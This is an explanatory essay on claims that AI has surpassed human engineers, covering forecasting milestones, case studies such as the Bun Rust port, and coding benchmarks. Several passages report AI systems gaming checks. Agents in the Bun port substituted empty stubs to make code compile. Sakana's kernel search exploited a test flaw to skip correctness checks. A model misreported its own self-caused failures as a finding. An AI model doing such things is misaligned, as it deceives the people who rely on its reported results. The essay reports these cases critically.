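# Claims that AI is passing human engineers: the evidence and how to test it

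## What it means to say that AI has passed human engineers

Engineers, investors and journalists increasingly say that AI systems match or surpass human engineers. They mostly mean large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and code. Companies set these models up as agents that write code, run it, read the result and try again, sometimes for hours without human direction. People who see an agent finish an impressive job often conclude that AI will soon improve itself faster than anyone can follow.

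An AI with the full range of human abilities is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", and notes that people now use it as shorthand for many kinds of capable system. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), a mathematical model for forecasting AI progress, mostly abandons the term because everyone defines it differently. Takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. "Singularity" is an older word for roughly the same thing.

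Two articles from late November 2026 inferred takeoff from a run of fast results. *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (VentureBeat, 2026) listed ten days of results, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and declared that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", while granting that human researchers still set the agenda. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) used a similar list, which also included an AI naming the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. Such a run of results is some evidence that models are improving quickly, but hardly any evidence of takeoff, which is a claim about why they are improving.

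### Six claims that travel as one

People who say that AI has passed human engineers may be making any of at least six claims: that an AI did one hard task, that it matches a typical engineer on a class of tasks, that it beats the best experts, that it could replace engineers, that it is speeding up AI progress, or that this speed-up is self-reinforcing. A hypothetical case shows how much additional support is needed to get from each claim to the next.

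Suppose a payments company asks an AI agent to translate its billing program from an old language into a newer one. The team had set aside four months for the work, but the agent finishes in a weekend, and the new program passes all 3,000 of the old one's tests. An engineer posts the story online, and by evening people are discussing AI takeoff in the replies.

The company knows that an AI did one hard task. Concluding that the agent matches a typical engineer on such jobs requires two more assumptions. The first is that this job was a fair sample, and that the company didn't, for example, try five programs and post the one that worked. The second is that other old programs come with equally thorough tests. Also, the four months was only the planned time, and nobody measured how long an engineer would have taken.

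Testing whether the agent beats the best experts requires a different comparison. Nobody asked a specialist in such translations, who might have needed two weeks and left fewer hidden faults.

Whether an AI that translates programs can replace engineers depends on what else engineers do. Someone also has to decide whether to translate a program or retire it, agree with the accountants on how it should round fractions of a cent, and respond when it bills a customer twice. If duties like these take up half of an engineer's time, an AI that translates perfectly would still leave half the job to the engineer.

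The payments company's billing program trains no models, so applying the example to AI progress means assuming that the agent is equally useful on an AI company's code and that writing code is what holds AI research back. The second assumption is doubtful. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagined AI that makes coding about 100 times faster and guessed that AI research would go about five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, argue about the results and decide what to try next. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, likewise argues that more code does not produce proportionally more research when other work is the bottleneck, though he notes that some colleagues disagree with his modelling. For example, if coding takes half of a project's time and nothing else changes, even instant coding only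 doubles the project's speed. A gain in people's productivity is therefore different from a gain in overall progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) stress that overall progress going 1.7 times faster is a much bigger deal than employees becoming 1.7 times more productive.

The last step assumes that each improvement will bring the next one sooner, even though the easy ideas go first and computing power is limited. A speed-up can be large and still level off. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes the AI company Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which has two parts. Progress must be going, or look set to go, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than, say, more computing power.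 Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, but her forecast of superintelligence within a year depends on a further condition, stated in her subtitle as "If acceleration compounds".

The six claims also need not come true in order. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report from February, objected that the report's argument left out the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it. The fifth claim can therefore be true while the fourth is false, and evidence against replacement is not evidence against acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, finds similar confusion in debates about how long is left "until AI". Mowshowitz lists six endpoints that people have in mind, from the first system with some particular ability to the point where human decisions no longer matter, and adds that even self-improvement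 has no single starting moment.

### Which humans, and under what conditions

A human baseline is the measured performance of specified people under specified conditions, used for comparison with an AI result. "Human-level" means matching a specified human baseline on a specified set of tasks, and the term has no fixed meaning unless both are given. "Superhuman" means better than the best available human experts on a specified set of tasks, with time and cost stated.

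The right comparison group depends on the claim. For the claim that AI has passed human engineers, the relevant measure is the AI's percentile among working engineers or, for a task like debugging compilers, among people who do it for a living. Burnell and colleagues want to place AI systems on the distribution of human cognitive ability, so they would recruit a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and report the percentage of them that the AI outperforms. That sample would not test a claim about engineers, because most adults cannot debug a compiler at all.

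Whether an AI outscores human engineers can depend on how long the humans are given. RE-Bench is a set of AI research engineering tasks, such as making a training program run faster, on which METR scored both people and models. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, give the median human score on five of its tasks as 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI at the time scored about 0.6, which is five times the two-hour human score but slightly below the eight-hour one. The AI score was also the best of several attempts, while the human figures are medians of single runs. Even an AI that beat nearly every recorded human run might not be superhuman. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that a score of 1.5 would beat about 95% of the human runs but only equal the best person's average, because the tasks differ in difficulty and luck affects individual runs.

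Burnell and colleagues would give people and AI the same tools. They would also test an AI system as a whole, including any search, code execution and helper models its maker has attached. They admit the awkward result that a model then seems more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, which they compare to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

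Engineers' tools now include AI, so an agent can be compared with engineers who use AI or with those who don't. The first comparison shows whether the people still add anything, and the second shows whether the agent can do their work. The results can differ, and headline writers seldom make clear which comparison they mean.

A claim that AI has passed human engineers should also include cost, because an agent might fix a fault as well as an engineer would but at ten times the price. Lifland and Jurkovic count a task as within an AI's reach only if the AI finishes it at least as quickly and cheaply as a person would.

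Published tests often leave most of this out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for models that interpret images. It found that 52 gave no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit for the people tested. Engineering benchmarks may do better, but the audit is a reason to check how a chart's "human" line was measured before trusting it. In chemistry and biology, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks testers to state how many people took part, how long they were allowed, how long they spent and what tools they could use. Reporting the same details in engineering tests would settle many arguments about whether AI has passed human engineers.

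### Work that a machine can check

A verifiable task is one whose result someone can check quickly and automatically, for example by running tests. Translating the billing program was close to an ideal example, because the translation succeeded if it passed the old tests. Deciding whether to translate the program at all required judgment, and the company might not learn for years whether it chose well.

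The difference matters because of how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning a model attempts a task many times, an automatic checker scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The method depends on the checker. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

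- people agree on what a good solution is
- a check takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the score follows real quality closely
- scores rank solutions by degree, beyond pass or fail

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that a model can practise a task where it can start over, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward automatically (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025). In another post that Willison quotes, Karpathy used this to explain why OpenAI's voice assistant fumbled silly questions while its best coding model could spend an hour coherently restructuring an entire code base.

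Wei goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, which is a bold extrapolation. Wei also notes that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties. So the tasks on which researchers can most easily measure AI are also the ones on which companies can most easily train it. Benchmark scores will tend to overstate how well AI does the rest of an engineer's work, even if nobody cheats and every score is correct.

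Some parts of engineering are harder to automate than others. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into implementing experiments, which means coding, running and monitoring them, and selecting experiments, which means having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results. They expect AI to automate implementation first, because there is plenty of code to train on and code is easier to evaluate. But they note that some coding is also hard to score, such as writing secure, clean code that does what the scientist in charge intended. Lifland and Jurkovic list other demands of the real job that an AI with a high RE-Bench score might not meet: working in code bases of more than 500,000 lines, following vague instructions with no tests supplied, and making several projects fit together.

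"Hard to verify" is a loose category. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader of the post expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the other kinds. Much physical engineering is at least expensive to check. A chip designer can simulate a circuit, but the final test requires manufacturing the chip, and testing a bridge takes even longer.

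Most of the evidence about engineers concerns software engineers and AI researchers, largely because their work is digital, much of it comes with automatic checks, and the companies that build the models employ them and can watch the models at work. There is some data for chip and hardware design. A result about programmers is weak evidence about civil or mechanical engineers unless someone can show that work in those fields can be checked in a similar way.

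### The forecasters' milestones

Forecasters who want to avoid the word AGI have defined narrower milestones. The most widely used come from the AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo and Lifland. The short definition of Automated Coder below follows the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Milestone | Short definition | Conditions in the fuller definition |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone keeps work going as fast as human coders without AI would |
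| Superhuman Coder (SC) | Does any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply | On 5% of computing power, 30 times as many agents as the company has human research engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | Matches the top researcher's judgment about experiments on 1% of computing power, and also qualifies as an AC |
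| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of US jobs that people can do remotely |

The Automated Coder milestone is based on a forced choice between using only human engineers and using only AI. A company could reach it and still employ all its engineers, because people and AI together may do better than either alone. Layoffs would not prove that a company had reached it, since companies lay people off for many reasons.

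Superhuman Coder is far stricter because of the two factors of 30, so a forecast for one milestone cannot be used as a forecast for the other. The definition of SAR has also changed. In the April 2025 version, Kokotajlo and Lifland applied the same factors of 30 to researchers, but the Project dropped them that December. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected SAR during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. That forecast is not comparable with forecasts made under the old definition.

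Outsiders cannot directly observe any of the four. TED-AI is the closest to observable, because outsiders could test a released system across occupations, though a company might have such a system for months before releasing it. The other three depend on unreleased models, the share of computing power they use, and what a company would do in a hypothetical situation. Forecasters therefore look for proxies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies engineers' speed, and estimate that AC corresponds to an uplift of around 20 to 32. They previously relied on the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability. They now doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to AC.

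Outsiders mostly see what companies publish. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported one such figure about the company's own model, Claude. To calculate uplift from that share, we would also need to know how much slower the same work would go without the AI. Access to internal evidence only partly solves this problem. METR's evaluators saw such evidence for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They added that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation even for people who could read all of it.

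## Single demonstrations and the testimony of engineers

On 3 January 2026, Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, posted on X about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Google had been trying since the previous year to build distributed agent orchestrators, systems that coordinate many AI agents, and her colleagues did not all agree on the design. Dogan gave Claude Code a description of the problem and, she wrote, "it generated what we built last year in an hour". PPC Land (2026) reports that the post drew 5.4 million views within hours.

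Dogan admitted in the same post that the result was not perfect, and she added details over the next day. She said the description was three paragraphs long and left out anything proprietary. In a reply that Willison (2026) reproduces, she described the project as "a toy version on top of some of the existing ideas". She explained that Google had built several versions of the system during the year, with different tradeoffs and no clear winner. She wrote that a coding agent given the best surviving ideas could produce a decent toy version in about an hour. She called the result a useful starting point but not production grade.

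Google's engineers therefore spent the year finding out which designs were good, while Claude Code spent the hour building a small version of one. Dogan said that her prompt did not go into design choices and that Claude Code still arrived at the pattern she already considered ideal, which is surprising. But her account is hard to reconcile with her remark about prompting an agent with the surviving ideas, and readers would need to see the three paragraphs of her prompt to know how much of the design she supplied.

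Most of this disappeared as the story spread. The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026) has her clarification at the top but keeps its original headline, and the "Key Points" box added to one version omits the word "toy". PPC Land opened by comparing an hour with "a full year" and did not mention the toy version until several paragraphs later.

Still, Dogan is a better witness than most. She works for a competitor of Anthropic, so she had no commercial reason to praise its product, and she knew the field well enough to judge its output. She advised sceptics to try an agent on a subject in which they are already expert, so that they could judge the output too.

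### Seven questions to ask of a demonstration

Doctors publish case reports, which describe what happened to a single patient. A good case report can establish that something happens at all, but it cannot establish how often, and readers need the details to know what it is a case of. Engineering demonstrations deserve the same treatment. Seven details matter most:

- Who wrote the specification? Deciding what to build can take longer than building it, as it did at Google.
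- Did an existing program or test suite serve as an answer key? An agent that can compare its output with a correct answer can keep trying until the two match.
- How much did people steer? "One engineer" could be someone who typed a request and went home, or someone who watched the agents for days.
- How many attempts failed? The count should include projects that the builder tried and never wrote about.
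- What did it cost, including hardware and people's time?
- Where does the figure for human time come from? Somebody may have measured it, or only guessed.
- How did the result hold up in use? Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

Dogan answered some of these questions in her posts. An expert wrote the specification after working on the problem for a year, the result was a prototype, and the time given for the human work was the length of a project with a different aim. She did not say how much the work cost or how many attempts failed.

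The people who ran the other demonstrations in this section all worked for companies that make or sell the AI tools they demonstrated. They know the most about how the work went, and some are very frank about it, but they also chose which projects to publish.

### Porting Bun and Copilot to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and his team kept finding crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many memory-management mistakes before the program runs. In May 2026 Sumner used Claude to translate all of Bun's Zig code, 535,496 lines excluding comments, and merged the result after 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the process in unusual detail. It discloses that Sumner works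 at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a model the company had not yet released.

The agents could check their work about as well as any software project allows. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation with as few changes in behaviour as possible, so the old code served as the specification. Because Bun's test suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, the same tests could run against both versions. On one Linux system the suite made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on every platform, and he reports that no tests were skipped or deleted.

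Sumner also guided the agents closely. Before any translation began, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust, then tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. When he started the full run, agents began undoing one another's work within about two minutes. Later, when he asked them to get everything to compile, they replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, which someone who knew Bun less well might have missed. He dealt with such problems by changing the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself, and he spent most of the 11 days reading their output to find more.

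At Anthropic's list prices, the AI use came to about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. This is an informed guess that nobody is likely to check, because he also says the team would never have done the job by hand and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. "A year's work in 11 days" therefore compares the port with a project that nobody would have started. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) raises another alternative, an aggressive restructuring of the Zig code, and adds that we don't know which would have been cheaper.

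Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, and his team has fixed them all. Over a million checks had failed to catch one of them, in which a necessary step sat inside an assertion, a line that checks whether the program is behaving as expected. Zig ran that line in every build, but Rust leaves it out of the builds that go to users, so a feature broke for users while it still worked in the developers' own builds.

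Outsiders have confirmed the main facts. In July Willison searched his copy of Claude Code, found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun, and concluded that the port was already running on millions of devices. Prisma, which sells database tools, tested the port under its own workload. Its engineers found that the rewrite helped and that the new code was easier to contribute to, but wrote that the translated code still needed review and that its "unsafe" code, where a programmer has switched off some of Rust's memory checks, needed an audit. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which the team had an AI generate a week after the merge, lists 13,365 unsafe blocks, of which about 9,300 could become ordinary safe code. It also flags some functions that are wrongly labeled "safe".

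The harshest critic is Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and whose relations with Bun's team had broken down. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in Zig should be enough to validate a million lines of Rust that he calls unreviewed. (Sumner says he read a lot of the code himself, though clearly not all of it.) The objection is good, but it is mostly about quality. The tests work well for checking that the new program behaves like the old one in the cases they cover, but poorly for finding bugs that both versions share.

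Kelley also complains that Sumner credits Rust with gains, such as a smaller program file, that came from unrelated engineering. Sumner's own figures partly support this. The file shrank by 18 megabytes on Linux, and the initial port accounts for only 6.8 of them. But Kelley concedes that AI could do the job: "I didn't think the technology was there, to pull off this stunt." He adds that Sumner did it. Because Kelley is a hostile expert, his concession is stronger evidence than posts by admirers.

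GitHub ran something close to a second trial when it ported its Copilot runtime, the program that manages a coding agent's sessions, tools and calls to AI models, to Rust. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that agents wrote most of the new version, more than 800,000 lines of Rust, in about 14.5 weeks for roughly $120,000. GitHub advertised this on X as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović, who gave his own video a similar title, calls that true in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub drove the port, while teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other software.

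*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) presents the migration as a rewrite that was unaffordable before agents existed. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub as writing that a whole team would have needed a year or two, so the human-time figure is again the builder's own estimate.

The two ports differ most in speed, mainly because of how cautiously each team chose to proceed and not because of the AI. Sumner replaced everything at once because he thought a gradual port would fill Bun with temporary code. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub went piece by piece, through 128 separately submitted sets of changes, and kept releasing new versions throughout. In late August GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's command-line tool now ran on the Rust runtime, with its terminal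 interface still in TypeScript. GitHub took about nine times as long as Sumner to produce a similar amount of code, but the AI bill was roughly 15 cents a line for GitHub and 16 for Bun.

### A compiler, a browser and two large numbers

In both ports, a working program supplied the design. Anthropic's C compiler is a harder test in that respect, because the agents had no old code to translate. A compiler turns the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how he set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, to write one that could compile Linux. The agents worked without internet access for two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced a compiler of 100,000 lines of Rust that could build a working Linux for three families of processor.

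Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, left the coding to the agents and put most of his own effort into the tests and feedback that guided them. The agents had existing compiler test suites to check their work against. When they moved on to Linux, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and repeatedly overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, a mature compiler developed over decades, as a reference. A test program compiled a small random selection of the Linux files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the result failed to run, the fault was in the small selection, so each agent could work on a different bug.

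Carlini lists serious limits in the finished compiler. Starting Linux on an ordinary PC requires a small piece of 16-bit code. The agents' version came to over 60 kilobytes, against a limit of 32, so their compiler calls GCC for that step, which Carlini describes as cheating. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produces slower code than GCC does with none. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones, and he judged that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model. He doesn't estimate how long a human would have taken, and says only that doing it himself would have cost far more. The compiler is not a suitable replacement for GCC, but very few engineers could have written it in two weeks.

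In January 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that hundreds of agents had worked on a web browser for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. Michael Truell, its chief executive, described the part that draws web pages as built from scratch and said that the browser "kind of" worked. Programmers who downloaded the code found that it did not compile and that it relied on existing components, including HTML and CSS parsers from Servo, an older browser engine. Cursor soon repaired the build. Willison then tried the browser and found that it produced readable pages with visible glitches.

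On inspection, the project turned out to be a rough prototype with some borrowed parts, though even that would have been remarkable a year earlier. Its million lines of code were never a good measure of what it achieved. Carlini's agents wrote a tenth as much code, but anyone can check their result by testing whether Linux starts.

The factoring records of September 2026 are not in doubt, because anyone can verify them by multiplying the factors together. RSA numbers are products of two large primes, and much of the world's encryption depends on how hard it is to recover the primes. Cryptographers published a series of these numbers as challenges, and the public record for factoring one had been 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's Devin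 agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude.

It is harder to tell how much of the credit belongs to the agents. People had devised the method and written the original open-source software. The agents adapted it to run on graphics processors, which AI companies own in large numbers, and the computation used machines that would otherwise have stood idle. A record can also stand for six years because few people want to use that much hardware to break it. To isolate the agents' contribution, one would have to give a specialist the same machines and time the same adaptation.

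### Two disputed claims of superhuman engineering

None of these builders claimed to have beaten the best engineers in the world at their own work. Google came close to claiming this for chip design. Before a factory can make a chip, engineers must decide where on the silicon to put its memory and logic, a step called floorplanning. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, Nature, 2021) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to place the large components one at a time. Its training score combined estimates of how much wire a layout would need and how crowded it would be. The model practised on earlier chip blocks before working on a new one. The paper reports that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable" to those on which human experts spent months. Google has since described the layouts as superhuman.

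The human baseline was Google's engineers, working on parts of its AI chips. Those designs are confidential, so outsiders could not rerun the comparison. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) tested a best-effort reconstruction of the method on public designs. Human experts, a commercial program and simulated annealing (a search technique from the 1980s) mostly did better. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) argued that the Nature paper had also left out details that readers needed and had compared the method with weak alternatives.

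In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that Cheng and colleagues had not properly tested the published method. They said Cheng's team had not first trained the method on earlier blocks, had used far less computing power, had stopped training too soon and had chosen chips made with older technology. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and that Google had used the method's layouts in several generations of its chips. Nature investigated the dispute, let the original paper stand and published an addendum.

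This is a strong reply to the critics' experiment, because denying a learning system most of its training is a poor way to find out how good it is. It gives less support to the description "superhuman". Google put the layouts into real products, which is good evidence that the method works, and much better evidence than a test score. But the claim to have surpassed human engineers rests on a comparison with one company's staff, on designs that nobody else can examine. A convincing test would use public designs and give the best experts the best available tools.

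The second claim was discredited much faster. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, published *The AI CUDA Engineer* in February 2025. CUDA kernels are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors, and few engineers are good at making them fast. Sakana's system had language models write kernels, discarded those that gave wrong answers, timed the rest and used the fastest as starting points for the next round. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard code in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Almost at once, programmers on X reran a kernel that Sakana had reported as about 150 times faster and found that it was roughly three times slower than the code it was supposed to beat.

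Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the way the test program handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers. Apparently a kernel could copy the right answer from where the reference program had left it in memory, without computing anything. The headline figures were therefore wrong, though some of the speed-ups were real. The company apologised and began repairing the tests and revising its results.

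This could have happened without anyone at Sakana being dishonest, because the system kept whatever scored well and a kernel that does no work is very fast. The agents that filled Bun with empty stand-ins had found the same kind of shortcut, but Sumner was reading their output. Skilled engineers have worked on PyTorch for years, so a hundredfold improvement was a reason to inspect the test before announcing the result.

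### How often, and on what other tasks

If the seven questions about a demonstration all have satisfactory answers, it proves that AI can do the task under the conditions of that case. In Bun's case, the program's creator supervised the work and had an unreleased model, an excellent test suite and $165,000 worth of computing. GitHub's port, done by a different team with a different procedure, makes it unlikely that Bun's result was a fluke.

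Neither port gives a success rate, since outsiders don't know how many similar projects failed and went unreported. Carlini's compiler is more informative because he had set the same project for earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a functioning compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any big real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Three results on one task don't show how models perform on other tasks, but they do show that the models improved on this one and give some idea of how fast.

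People are quick to extend a result to other work. When news of the Bun port broke, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, concluded that Bun could be in "probably any language they want in roughly a week or two". That is plausible for Bun, because its tests would work just as well for a third language, but it would not follow for a program with few tests.

Willison also quotes Paul Dix, who thinks that people underrate the port when they dismiss it because the agents had an old program to compare against. Dix has a point, since engineers have had old programs and test suites for decades and still regarded rewriting a large system as a terrible idea. Having something to compare against was never enough to make the job easy. But Dix writes that AI can produce highly complex software "if you can build a verification system and give proper direction". In a new project, somebody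 has to do both of those things first, and they can take up most of the time. PPC Land quotes a reply to Dogan from an engineer named Gene Sobolev, who had used coding agents to reproduce in a couple of hours a system that had taken three years. Sobolev said that this was possible only because of the three years, and that a new idea had taken a few months just to understand.

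## Benchmarks and tests built from real jobs

Unlike a single demonstration, a benchmark gives a success rate. If a model solves 400 of 500 problems, the 100 failures are recorded too. The score doesn't show whether the problems resemble an engineer's work or whether the model had already seen the answers.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

For about two years, the best-known tests of AI programmers were SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues published in 2023, and a cleaned-up version called SWE-bench Verified. Each problem starts with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request from a real open-source project. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the issue was resolved, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A scoring program applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen, which failed on the old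 code and passed once a human programmer had fixed it. It also runs tests that the old code already passed, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch succeeds only if all the tests pass.

The original set had 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects, and the best model at the time solved about 2% of them. Some of the problems were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests rejected good solutions. OpenAI had 93 developers screen a large sample, and in August 2024 it released 500 of the problems that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o solved a third of them. By the end of 2025 the leading models solved about 80%, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Scores so close to 100% no longer distinguish the leading models, a problem known as saturation.

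In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had trained on the answers. The issues and their fixes are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite the human fix, or other details, for some problems. Screening by developers had also missed many bad tests. OpenAI's reviewers went through 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and judged that 59% had faults serious enough to reject correct work. In one problem, the tests called a function by a name that the issue never mentioned.

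At least 16% of the whole set is therefore faulty, which makes a score of 94% odd. A model can reach that score only by passing many tests that a competent solution might fail, which suggests that it remembers the published fix or is good at guessing what the tests require. OpenAI had some interest in retiring a test on which Anthropic led, but it reported the same leak in its own model.

A patch can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable to maintainers. In a METR study published in March 2026, four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models from 2024 and 2025. METR concluded that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches they reviewed, all of which their projects had already accepted, and METR's estimate adjusts for this inconsistency. METR also warned that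 the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. In an earlier METR study of 18 tasks, an agent passed the tests on 38% of them but produced nothing ready to merge.

These models are old by now, and newer ones may write patches that maintainers like better. But the gap between passing tests and being acceptable comes from the tests as much as the models. Automatic tests don't measure whether code is readable, follows the project's conventions or will cause problems later.

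Even with perfect tests, SWE-bench Verified would have covered a narrow kind of work. The developers who screened the problems estimated that about nine in ten would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half of the problems come from one project, the web framework Django. In every case, someone else had already noticed the problem, written it down and decided it deserved fixing.

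### Its successors

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 with longer problems from more projects. To discourage AI companies from training on the problems, it took the public ones from projects whose licences require anyone who reuses the code to share their own, and it took others from private code. The leading models solved about 23% of the problems at first. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 80.3% and GPT-5.5 Pro solved 58.6%, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

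Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal, was useful for an even shorter time. In September 2026 MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, reported scores of 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 37.3% for its GPT-5.6 Sol. Latent Space (2026), a newsletter for AI engineers, reported 55.8% for Fable 5.1. By late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) was calling the benchmark saturated.

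MirrorCode, made by METR and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, sets much longer tasks. The agent has to rebuild an existing program that it can run but whose code it cannot see. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the leading model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56% of the tasks. On one of the largest, an AI worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

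56% is impressive for a job few engineers would want. But agents can check all their work against the old program, as they could in the Bun and Copilot ports. Agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's other tasks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes METR's guess that this is because the specification is precise and checkable, because AI companies already train on similar tasks, or both.

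### Epoch tries to automate its own staff

People can also test AI on work that somebody needs done. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly at work, judging the results as an employer would, and repeating the test as models improve. Anson Ho, the researcher who wrote it, tried this on his own job in February 2026, and AI failed all the tasks.

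In October Epoch ran a larger version. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the set-up in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would have, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

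Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, meaning their work met 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) insist in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work. The models may also have met mainly the easier items, so the score doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job.

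In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphics, put so much information into a chart that readers would have struggled to learn anything from it, while an Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean and simple one. A program could have caught the output limit if someone had thought to check for it, but it would have had much more trouble recognizing that the chart was hard to read.

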